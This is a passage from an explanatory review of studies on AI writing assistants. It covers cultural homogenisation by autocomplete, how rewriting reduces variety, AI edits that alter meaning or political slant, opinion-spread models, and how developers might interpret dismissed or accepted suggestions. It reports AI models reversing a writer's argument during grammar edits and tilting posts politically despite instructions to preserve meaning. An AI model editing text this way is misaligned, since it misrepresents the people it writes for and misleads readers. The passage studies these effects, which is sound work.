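Indian style therefore moved further, but the difference is modest. Autocomplete also made essays more alike within each country, so part of the convergence is unrelated to nationality. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although they come from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

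Two further measures support the finding. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on unaided essays and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, little better than the 55% it would have scored by answering "Indian" every time. Writers have little reason to name a dish or a festival in a leave email, so the program probably had to rely on style.

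The other measure is the share of different words in an essay, which roughly measures how varied its vocabulary is. Indian writers had a lower share than Americans without autocomplete and reached the American level with it, while the American share hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence that it was the Indian writers who changed, but a more varied vocabulary is not obviously a loss.

The loss is easier to see in the essays themselves. One unaided essay on Diwali mentions worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted one still mentions lighting lamps, but describes "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount among Indian and American participants. Heavier use might explain some of it, since Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%. Agarwal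 and colleagues regard this difference as part of the result, which is reasonable for studying what happens when a company gives everyone the same assistant. But it leaves open how much the Indian participants' style would change if both groups accepted suggestions equally often.

### How much variety does rewriting remove?

Rewriting tools can change every sentence at once. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports that AI rewriting reduces the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. That figure comes from an experiment much smaller than the study's full set of more than 880,000 texts, most of which were used to track trends over time.

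For that experiment, the researchers used 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all published before the release of ChatGPT. Three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) rewrote each text after a plain request such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers then scored the complexity of every text by combining five features, including the range of vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. A lower variance in these scores means the texts have become more alike.

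Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so describing the change as a fall in variance makes it sound larger than it is. A 50% fall in variance reduces the standard deviation by about 29%, and a 21% fall reduces it by about 11%.

The effect also depended on the model and the request. Variance halved when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, but rose by about 23%, just short of statistical significance, when it corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting usually makes texts more uniform, whether or not it also alters their meaning. But no writers were involved who could reject changes, so it shows what happens when people accept a whole rewrite. People who accept only some of the changes would presumably lose less variety.

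### Trends over time

In the larger part of their study, Sourati and colleagues examined whether real-world writing has become more uniform, using about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in complexity declined in all three. It had already been falling for years in the abstracts, where the decline became steeper.

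Many other things changed over the same period, so the researchers also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news articles. The result for the stories is fragile, because the forecast uses 20 months of past values and only 24 months of data follow ChatGPT's release. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether people were writing differently, because a forum becomes more uniform if a tenth of its stories come straight from a chatbot, even if every human contributor writes as before.

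Counts of individual words have the same problem. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 490,000 English-language web pages and counted 27 words and phrases that AI models favour, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, these terms appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 26 times in early 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled and Oxford commas rose by 63%.

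Suppose that people still use the listed words 12 times per 10,000, and that a third of new pages are AI-written and use them 54 times. The average would then be 26, even though no human writer had changed. The average would also be 26 if no pages were AI-written and everyone had picked up the words from reading chatbots. Pew's detector found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, so AI-written pages could explain most of the rise, but the counts cannot rule out that people also picked up some of the words from chatbots. The counts also cannot distinguish either explanation from people accepting the words one suggestion at a time.

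The timing is also puzzling, because the listed words had reached 26 per 10,000 by early 2024 and have stayed near that level since, while the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from about 4% to 9%. Newer models may use these words less, or the mix of pages may have changed. Sourati and colleagues plausibly suggest that people may imitate AI style without using the tools. Unscripted speech, or text that people type with the assistant switched off, would be a better place to look for this imitation.

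### Who bears the cost of a shared standard?

Convergence in style is a question of values because it disadvantages some writers more than others. In the autocomplete experiment, Americans could accept suggestions that already suited them. Indian participants reworked accepted suggestions in slightly more of their tasks than Americans did (64% against 59%) and gained less speed from each one they accepted. Refusing the help may also put people at a disadvantage. Sourati and colleagues warn that employers could come to favour applicants whose AI-assisted prose fits the expected style over those who write distinctively.

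Biased suggestions can also disadvantage the person being described. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write career plans for a fictional graduate, whose name and pronouns were the only details that varied. A classifier measured the share of sentences about goals and achievement, as opposed to warmth and cooperation. Among students without AI, the share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men. Among those using a chatbot secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes, the gap was 24 points, mostly because students used less of this language about women. Among those whose chatbot was told to avoid stereotypes, it was 3 points. Each figure compares only about 20 essays on men with 20 on women, but the 3-point gap suggests that a well-chosen default can also make writing fairer.

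There is a good case for a shared standard too. Arnold and colleagues suggested in 2018 that steering people towards typical phrasing could help second-language writers sound right in an unfamiliar setting. The film reviewers in India did use suggestions this way. One replaced "warm and funny" with "funny and heartwarming" because it was closer to what they meant. Autocomplete also cut the average time Indian participants took by 35%, compared with 30% for Americans. A uniform style can also make it harder to discriminate against people because of how they write. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer authors' age, gender, politics and personality from their texts, and the classifiers became less accurate after AI rewrote the texts.

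As with dialect, the case is strongest when the writer is trying to meet the standard. It is weaker for an essay about Diwali, where the writer is a better source on the subject than the model. The case also depends on there being one standard to share. India had about 129 million non-native speakers of English at the 2011 census, according to Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, and many of them write mainly to one another. Two coworkers in Mumbai, for example, gain little from an assistant that makes their emails sound American.

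## Do AI edits change what a text says, and do small changes add up?

An edit to a sentence's wording can also change its claim. In a 2021 essay, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When researchers later asked the model Claude Haiku to revise the essay for grammar, it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and it dropped "perhaps". The conclusion was still that America was not ready, but the reason was now the opposite of the student's.

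The example comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which compared how people and models revise the same text. The study used 86 essays in which university students had argued for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and asked for five kinds of revision, from a grammar check to an expansion.

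To measure the changes, they converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with Indian and American essays. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short distance in many directions. The models' revisions usually moved them further, and mostly in the same direction. When making general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, while students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

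Edits can move essays in the same direction without giving them the same opinion, because these lists of numbers also reflect style. Removing every "I" from an essay, for example, will change its numbers too. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the edits pushed essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they support this with examples, and scoring every essay's stance before and after editing would have been better evidence.

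### How much does a grammar check change?

The paper claims that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only for grammar edits. However, the prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", did not forbid other changes, and the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Following both the prompt and the comments would likely mean changing the content.

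Grammar edits moved the essays much less when the researchers left out the comments. The average shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. The paper's label "minimal" for another type of edit is also misleading, because the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Without comments, this prompt moved essays much further than the grammar prompt on a second measure of meaning, about nine times as far for Gemini and nearly five times as far for GPT-5 mini.

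Asking for a grammar check therefore probably changes the meaning of most essays very little, while asking for a rewrite changes it much more. The average is only partly reassuring, because one reversed sentence barely affects the score of a whole essay, even if that sentence states the writer's conclusion.

### Neutral essays about money

No writers were present to reject the edits to the 86 essays, so Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 native English speakers in the United States. Participants wrote an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly gave 55 of them a chat window with GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote unaided. They then divided the 55 into 28 who had generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, in some cases none, and 27 who had relied on it heavily.

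GPT-4o classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would have been.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey what they thought. The experiment cannot show this, because the researchers did not ask participants for their views on money and happiness beforehand. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no firm view has more reason to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. If the light users were about as neutral as the control group, the increase would be about 34%, which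 might be too small to detect in a sample of 100.

Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the loss of voice.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined professional writing, using peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference forbade reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but a detector classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI review. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13. That is a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point.

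Human reviews were also 32% more likely to name clarity as a strength, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. A reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may already have been more lenient or less interested in clarity.

### How readers see the writer

A better way to isolate the effect of AI is to compare texts the same person produced with and without it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant gave an opinion on three political propositions, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph of at least 100 words. For each proposition, one of three models (Claude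 Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) received one of these three versions and wrote its own paragraph from it. Participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they seldom changed anything.

The researchers then asked 10,017 other people to rate the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, covering political opinion, writing quality, personality, emotions and demographics. These readers did not know who had written the paragraphs or that AI was involved. The main analysis left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would send a version they liked less.

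With AI assistance, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8), more optimistic (9.6), and less angry (3.7). The largest change was that their paragraphs seemed more informative, by 23.4 points. Readers also guessed that the writers were better educated and had higher incomes. All three models had similar effects.

The gain averaged 7.8 points but varied widely between writers. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Part of this gap may be regression to the mean. Only about ten readers rated each paragraph, so some paragraphs scored low by chance, and a second paragraph would tend to score higher whether the writer or the AI wrote it. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a hesitant writer's text contains more hesitation that the AI can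 remove.

These changes are distortions only if a writer's own paragraph is the better guide to what they think. It may not be, because a hurried paragraph can make a firm opinion seem weaker than it is. Among writers who preferred the AI version, 52% said it was because it reflected their opinion better. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Writers also disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme, averaging 35 on a scale where 100 meant full agreement that this was acceptable.

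The effect was roughly half as large when the model received the writer's full paragraph instead of only a numerical rating or bullet points. Across the 20 dimensions that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points with only a numerical rating, 10.2 with bullet points, 6.0 with the full paragraph and an instruction to "improve" it, and 4.8 with the full paragraph and an instruction to "rewrite" it.

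### Trust and persuasion

Two later experiments tested whether these impressions affect what readers do and believe. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first study, each containing a writer's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one. AI had changed readers' ratings a great deal in half of the pairs and very little in the other half.

In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, a reader received 20 pence and chose how much to send to its author. Readers understood that the researchers would triple this amount and that the author could then send some back, so sending more meant trusting the author more. On average, readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more. The difference was 2.49 pence in high-distortion pairs and 0.58 pence in low-distortion pairs.

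In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs, and the researchers detected none in the low-distortion pairs.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gains in trust and persuasion come specifically from AI that distorts. The evidence for this is weaker than for the gains themselves, because the researchers sorted existing pairs by distortion rather than varying it at random. AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so many of the high-distortion pairs probably set a polished paragraph against a poor one. The distortion score also averaged all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness.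 Readers may have found the better-argued paragraph more convincing, whether or not its author seemed more extreme.

### Why neutral in one study and extreme in the other?

In the American study, heavy users of a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money, while in the British study, AI-assisted writers seemed more extreme about politics. The most likely explanation is that the models were given different information about the writers' opinions. The model in the British study always received the writer's opinion, even if only as a number, whereas participants in the American study could ask the chatbot to answer the essay question without telling it their view. A model may well discuss both sides unless it is given an opinion, in which case it can argue fluently for that opinion and leave out the writer's doubts.

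The tasks also differed in how much they encouraged a firm answer. A writer asked whether money leads to happiness can sensibly answer "up to a point". Writers given a proposition such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens" are expected to agree or disagree, and they have little room for the other side in a paragraph of 100 to 150 words.

The two measures could give these two results even on the same texts. Suppose AI moves 10 of 100 texts from mild agreement, at 60 on the scale, to the midpoint of 50, and moves the other 90 six points further from the midpoint. A judge sorting the texts into yes, no and neutral would find more neutral ones. Readers rating each text's distance from the midpoint would find that the average distance had risen by 4.4 points.

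The finding about extremity is the more reliable of the two because it compares writers with themselves. It also seems to be the better guide to what happens when people ask for help with an existing draft. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask the same model to write about both money and politics, with and without the writer's opinion, and have the same readers rate all the results.

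### Models told to keep the meaning

An assistant could make people on both sides seem more extreme without favouring either. If it moves one writer from 30 to 25 and another from 70 to 75, the average stays at 50. Directional bias is the average amount by which an assistant moves texts on a topic towards one side, so here it is zero even though both texts changed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for directional bias in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They asked the models to improve Twitter posts and to turn written arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics in all. They told the models to preserve the original's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

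Despite the instructions, the models moved posts in a consistent direction on most topics, and the direction was mostly the same across models. Their edits made posts more favourable to gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to atheism and the death penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*. For a few combinations of model and topic, the researchers found no statistically significant bias.

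Some of this bias may be general positivity. When Google's Gemma 3 improved Twitter posts, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A partisan model would be unlikely to favour both. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study also found AI-assisted writers more optimistic. But positivity cannot explain why models' edits moved posts towards opposing the death penalty, so some of the bias must depend on the topic. Positivity can also have political effects, because it softens criticism and strengthens support.

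Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will edit, as the correlation between the two was only moderate (0.41). For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to turn posts against it.

The researchers assumed that users would reject an edit that reversed their position, so their main analysis kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue. The results were similar without this restriction. They did not ask people to rate the posts, so the classifiers may have counted some changes of tone as changes of opinion.

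### LinkedIn's withdrawn tool

The paper's main example of this kind of editing was LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which the company has since withdrawn. LinkedIn announced the removal in July 2026, along with a button for reporting "AI slop", or low-quality AI content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company's stated concern was low-quality and inauthentic posts, not political bias.

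Its replacement, Post Proofreader, is for paying members and shows tracked changes before the user applies them (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*). Tracked changes should help a writer notice that "perks" and "cons" have changed places. They help less with directional bias, because each edit may be a reasonable choice of words and the pattern appears only across many users' posts.

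### An extra neighbour with a fixed opinion

To study what happens when many people use such a tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread through a social network. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, and the model then repeats the following steps.

1. Each person writes a post that expresses their current opinion, *x*.
2. The AI edits the post, so that readers see the opinion *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*. Here *v* is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the writer's opinion survives. A post already at *v* does not change.
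3. Each person reads the edited posts of their neighbours, meaning the people who influence them, and takes a weighted average.
4. Each person forms a new opinion by giving weight *k* to the opinion they started with and weight 1 − *k* to the average from step 3. A high *k* means that people hold strongly to their first opinion.

Combining these steps gives a single rule:

new opinion = *k* × first opinion + (1 − *k*)*m* × neighbours' average opinion + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*) × *v*

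The last term never changes and is the same for everyone with the same *k*, so the AI acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone listens to and whose opinion is always *v*. If *k* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.9, a person gives 20% of the weight to their first opinion, 72% to their real neighbours and 8% to the AI.

Suppose that *v* is 0.8 and that opinions start at an average of 0.5. Editing everyone's first post once raises the average opinion that readers see by 0.03, to 0.53. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.524, because they still give some weight to their original opinions. Their next posts start from 0.524, and the AI tilts those too. The average opinion people hold rises to 0.541 after the second round and 0.554 after the third, with each increase 72% as large as the one before. It levels off at about 0.586, a lasting shift of about 0.086, compared with the 0.03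 tilt from a single round of editing.

The ratio between the lasting shift and the one-off tilt is the amplification factor:

(1 − *k*) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*))

In the example this is 0.8 divided by 0.28, or about 2.9. The formula assumes that the AI edits every post, that everyone has the same *k*, and that influence is balanced, meaning that each person has the same total influence on others. A network of friends who influence one another equally can meet this last condition, but a network with celebrities does not. When *k* varies or influence is unbalanced, opinions still settle, but the size of the shift depends on who influences whom.

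### When does a small tilt grow?

The network amplifies the tilt only if *m*(1 − *k*) is greater than *k*. With *m* at 0.9, *k* must be below about 0.47. If people are more stubborn than that, the network reduces the tilt. At a *k* of 0.6, for example, the one-off tilt of 0.03 leaves a lasting shift of only about 0.019. Many people hold strongly to their opinions on subjects such as abortion, but nobody knows *k* well, and the result depends heavily on it.

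A high amplification factor does not necessarily mean a large shift, either. If *k* is still 0.2 but the AI edits more gently, with *m* at 0.99, the factor rises from 2.9 to 3.8. But the one-off tilt is only 0.003, and the lasting shift is about 0.012. The average opinion also cannot move past *v*, however long the process continues.

The simple rule in step 2 also conflicts with Röttger and colleagues' results. It pulls every opinion towards *v*, including those of people who already support the AI's side more strongly than *v*. With *v* at 0.8 and *m* at 0.9, a post at 0.9 becomes one at 0.89. Such edits bring people's expressed opinions closer together, but British readers found AI-assisted writers more extreme. To match their impressions, a rule would have to push many posts away from the middle, in both directions.

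Tsirtsis and colleagues used more flexible rules in their simulations, estimated from how Gemma 3 had edited real posts. They took the connections between users from samples of Twitter (about 80,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus. In the main comparison for abortion, the AI edited every post by 60% of users and none by the rest. The average opinion always shifted in the direction of the AI's bias, and the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. Shifts were larger when people were less stubborn, and largest when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

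Nobody has measured this effect on a real social network. The simulations used real connections between users, but the researchers generated the users' starting opinions and stubbornness at random. The simulated users also expressed an opinion on the topic in each of 100 rounds, whereas real users seldom post about abortion and also hear about it from sources no assistant has edited, such as friends and news reports. Both of these differences in how people post and get information would probably make the lasting shift smaller. However, the model leaves out any direct effect of an edited post on its own author, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that people's opinions can shift toward what an assistant helps them write.

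## What does a dismissed suggestion tell the assistant?

When a user dismisses a suggestion to replace "landlord" with "property owner", the dismissal doesn't show why. The user may think "property owner" is the worse term, or may just want to finish a letter to a tenant. A developer who wants the assistant to learn from dismissals has to work out which explanation is more likely. Acceptances raise the same difficulty, because a user can accept a suggestion without approving of it.

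### Reasons for dismissing a suggestion

A dismissed suggestion may mean that the user rejects the norm behind it, but the user may instead have missed the suggestion, been too busy to consider it, disliked the wording in that sentence, or wanted to keep their own voice.

People cannot report suggestions they missed, so there is little direct evidence about those. There is more evidence about suggestions that writers ignore because they are busy. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a text editor in which AI "partners" commented beside the draft. Participants wrote with the partners for a week and chose what each should comment on and when. They still often ignored the comments to preserve their flow. Since these writers had asked for the comments, ignoring advice does not show that a writer objects to that kind of advice.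 Zhang and colleagues also point out that a writer who pauses may be concentrating, stuck for ideas or rereading. Autocomplete that appears at every pause will therefore reach some writers when they would dismiss any suggestion.

*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found similar behaviour among peer reviewers. One said they would not revise a review after finishing it. Another read the feedback and ignored it, and several found it too generic to be useful.

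The interviews by Bhat and colleagues give the fullest account of why writers refuse suggestions. A trained writer wanted to open with an overview and refused suggestions that "jumped right into examples". Two people refused text that described experiences they had not had, though that would not stop somebody else from using it. Another thought a suggestion was "fine, but I'd rather articulate in my own way". The participant who came closest to rejecting a norm found the assistant "skewed in its agenda" and decided not to use its positive suggestions. All these refusals look the same in a log that records only whether the user accepted the suggestion.

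### A worked example with "landlord"

A developer can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of why a user dismissed a suggestion. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance that a user would dismiss the suggestion if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before seeing any response to the "landlord" flag, the developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the user rejects the norm, a 0.4 chance that the user is too busy or not paying attention, and a 0.3 chance that the user objects only in this case, because of the wording or a wish to keep their own voice. Suppose also that these users would dismiss the flag with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.6, respectively.

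After one dismissal, the products are 0.285, 0.28 and 0.18, which add up to 0.745, so the probability that the user rejects the norm is 0.285 divided by 0.745, or 0.38. After five dismissals, the same calculation gives 0.72. For a click on "do not suggest this again", suppose the chances are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.05.

| What the user has done | Rejects the norm | Inattentive | Objects only here |
|---|---|---|---|
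| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dismissed the flag once | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Dismissed it five times | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Clicked "do not suggest this again" once | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

One dismissal is weak evidence that a user rejects the norm, because all three kinds of user dismiss flags often. The click is much stronger evidence, even though half the users who reject the norm would never click. A user who rejects the norm is 25 times as likely to click as an inattentive one, and ten times as likely as one who objects only here. On these numbers, it takes eight dismissals to provide as much evidence as one click.

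The results also depend on the starting probabilities. If the developer had started with only a 0.1 probability that the user rejects the norm, and kept the other two probabilities in the same proportion to each other, five dismissals would raise it to 0.40 and a click would raise it to 0.63.

The figure of 0.72 also assumes that an inattentive user's responses to successive flags are independent, which is doubtful because many people respond out of habit. Suppose that 70% of inattentive users ignore every flag and the other 30% accept every flag. The chance that an inattentive user dismisses the first flag is still 0.7, but the chance of five dismissals in a row is now also 0.7, rather than 0.17. The estimate after five dismissals then falls from 0.72 to 0.43, only slightly above the 0.38 from a single dismissal. Real users probably fall between these extremes.

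Repeated dismissals within one document cause a similar problem. A novelist whose characters include a landlord has the same reason to dismiss the flag on every page, so five dismissals in one manuscript give the assistant less information than five in unrelated documents.

A user's other behaviour can help to identify why they dismissed a suggestion. A user who accepts the correction of "teh" and then dismisses the flag on "landlord" in the same line was probably paying attention. If the developer could rule out inattention completely, a single dismissal would put the probability that the user rejects the norm at 0.61. That estimate would be too high if the user fixes obvious typing errors by reflex and ignores everything else.

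### Why acceptance is no clearer

In the British study of political opinions, Röttger and colleagues found that writers changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. The writers then compared the result with the paragraph they had written themselves. They strictly preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%. Saving effort cannot explain this preference, because both paragraphs were already written.

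When the same writers rated how acceptable it was for AI to change how they came across, seeming clearer averaged 81 out of 100 and seeming more informative 72.5, but seeming more extreme averaged only 35. They also generally disliked AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background. The paragraphs they approved had all these effects. Some writers may not have noticed, and others may have accepted the changes they disliked to get the clarity. Either way, a writer who accepts a whole paragraph has not endorsed every change in it.

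A further experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how this could mislead a system that learns from acceptances. Their software generated several versions of each paragraph and chose the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's position least. With this step, the AI made writers seem 3.4 points more extreme, rather than 7.4. But the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the paragraphs also seemed less confident and less clear. A developer who judged the two systems by acceptance would have kept the one that distorted more.

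Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested how well students' decisions tracked the quality of suggestions. Students on an American data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had designed four to be flawed, including one that recommended a made-up theory with fictitious references. A randomly chosen group of 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 others also had to write a reason for each decision.

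Students who gave no reasons accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Half of all the suggestions were sound, so only about 55% of the accepted ones were sound. Rejections were somewhat more informative, since about 65% of the rejected suggestions were flawed. Students who had to give reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, so about 68% of the suggestions they accepted were sound and about 81% of those they rejected were flawed. These percentages would not carry over to a real product, where far fewer than half the suggestions would have such serious flaws. The comparison between the groups is still good evidence that a quick acceptance is only weak evidence of quality.

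The written reasons help explain why. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others applied a general rule ("extra evidence always nice") without checking whether the evidence suited their proposal. Some repeated the AI's own argument for the change, such as its claim that a new structure would improve the flow.

Students' reasons for rejecting suggestions could be just as unhelpful. Some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Among those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true, while 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. A user might likewise keep "landlord" only because "property owner" is longer. Asking users for reasons would improve the evidence, but a developer would still have to interpret the answers.

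### Learning from accepted phrases

A developer with thousands of logged responses can use them to change what the assistant suggests. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, developed an early method of doing this for keyboards that offer whole phrases. Their starting point was that the most probable phrase is not always the one a writer will choose. At the start of a restaurant review, "I love this place" is a safe prediction, but the reviewer may prefer "This was truly a wonderful experience", which they had not thought of.

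The method needs a keyboard that chooses its suggestions partly at random. For each suggestion, the software logs the text so far, the phrase it showed, the probability with which it chose that phrase, and the number of words the writer accepted. The developer can then estimate how a different model would perform without trying it on anyone:

estimated reward = average of (words accepted × new probability ÷ old probability)

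If the old keyboard suggested a phrase 1% of the time and the new one would suggest it 4% of the time, each logged response to that phrase counts four times. The researchers capped this weight (at 10 in their main analysis) so that a few rare phrases could not dominate the result. They then searched for the model with the highest estimated reward.

In one experiment, 74 people wrote reviews of the restaurant chain Chipotle and saw almost 30,000 suggestions. The adapted model favoured long words and pronouns, and the researchers estimated that writers would accept more of its text. They assumed that all writers had the same tastes, so their estimate applies to an average writer and can't show who wanted something different.

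Arnold and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated writer, which has some chance of writing a suggested phrase anyway. If the phrase is also attractive, their model multiplies that chance by a factor greater than 1, then rescales all the probabilities, including the probability of rejecting every suggestion, so that they add up to 1. The simulated writer therefore accepts attractive phrases more often, sometimes in place of what it had intended to say, and the acceptance alone does not show when this has happened.

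Suppose a writer has a 10% chance of writing "property owner" unprompted, and seeing it as a suggestion multiplies the odds by 5, perhaps because it sounds more formal. The chance of acceptance is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. For 10 of those 36 percentage points, the writer would have chosen the phrase anyway, and the keyboard only saved some typing. For the other 26, nearly three-quarters of acceptances, the suggestion replaced a different choice. The two cases look the same in the log, and a reward for accepted words counts them equally. A system trained on that reward would suggest "property owner" more often, even if the writers it diverted had good reason to keep "landlord".

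### Inferring a preference from edits

An edit contains more information than a yes or no, because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE, in which an assistant compares its drafts with the user's final versions and tries to describe the user's preferences in words. Their algorithm for this is called CIPHER.

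1. When the user requests a draft, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks and retrieves the preference it stored for each.
2. A language model combines these into one description, such as "informal, with short sentences", and CIPHER adds it to the instructions for the new draft.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
4. If the user changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, the language model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores that.

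The user can read and correct a description like this, which is an advantage over a hidden score. But a single edit usually fits several descriptions. If a user changes "property owner" back to "landlord" in a letter, the language model might infer that the user prefers plain words, prefers traditional terms, or wants the relationship with the tenant to be explicit. If the model acts on the second inference, it could later put "chairman" in a letter by someone who would never use that word.

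Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a storytelling style for news. Across 200 tasks, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Two simpler methods, which inferred a single preference for all documents, increased editing on summaries by 20% and 35% over the same baseline. An assistant that treats an objection as general when it applies to only one kind of document can therefore do worse than one that ignores the objection.

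CIPHER's last step treats an unedited draft as a sign that the user is satisfied. The British writers left 77% of their AI paragraphs untouched, even though many of those paragraphs distorted their opinions in ways they objected to. CIPHER would have counted each untouched paragraph as confirming whatever preference it had used.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simplified versions of this approach on real people. Drafts improved after a single example with simulated users, but giving the model earlier edits as examples produced no significant improvement with 30 human participants. A method that kept a written list of preferences seemed to work, but the eight people in that group mostly just deleted sentences, and the researchers did not trust the result. One inferred preference included the statement "the user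 shortened the summary significantly" but not the lengths of the two versions, so later summaries did not get shorter.

The researchers had also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, judging that they were probably not taking the task seriously. CIPHER's rule would have classed them as satisfied. The study was small and its algorithms were simpler than CIPHER, but it gives good reason to doubt results from simulated users, whose editing is diligent and unaffected by boredom.

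### Keeping the signals apart

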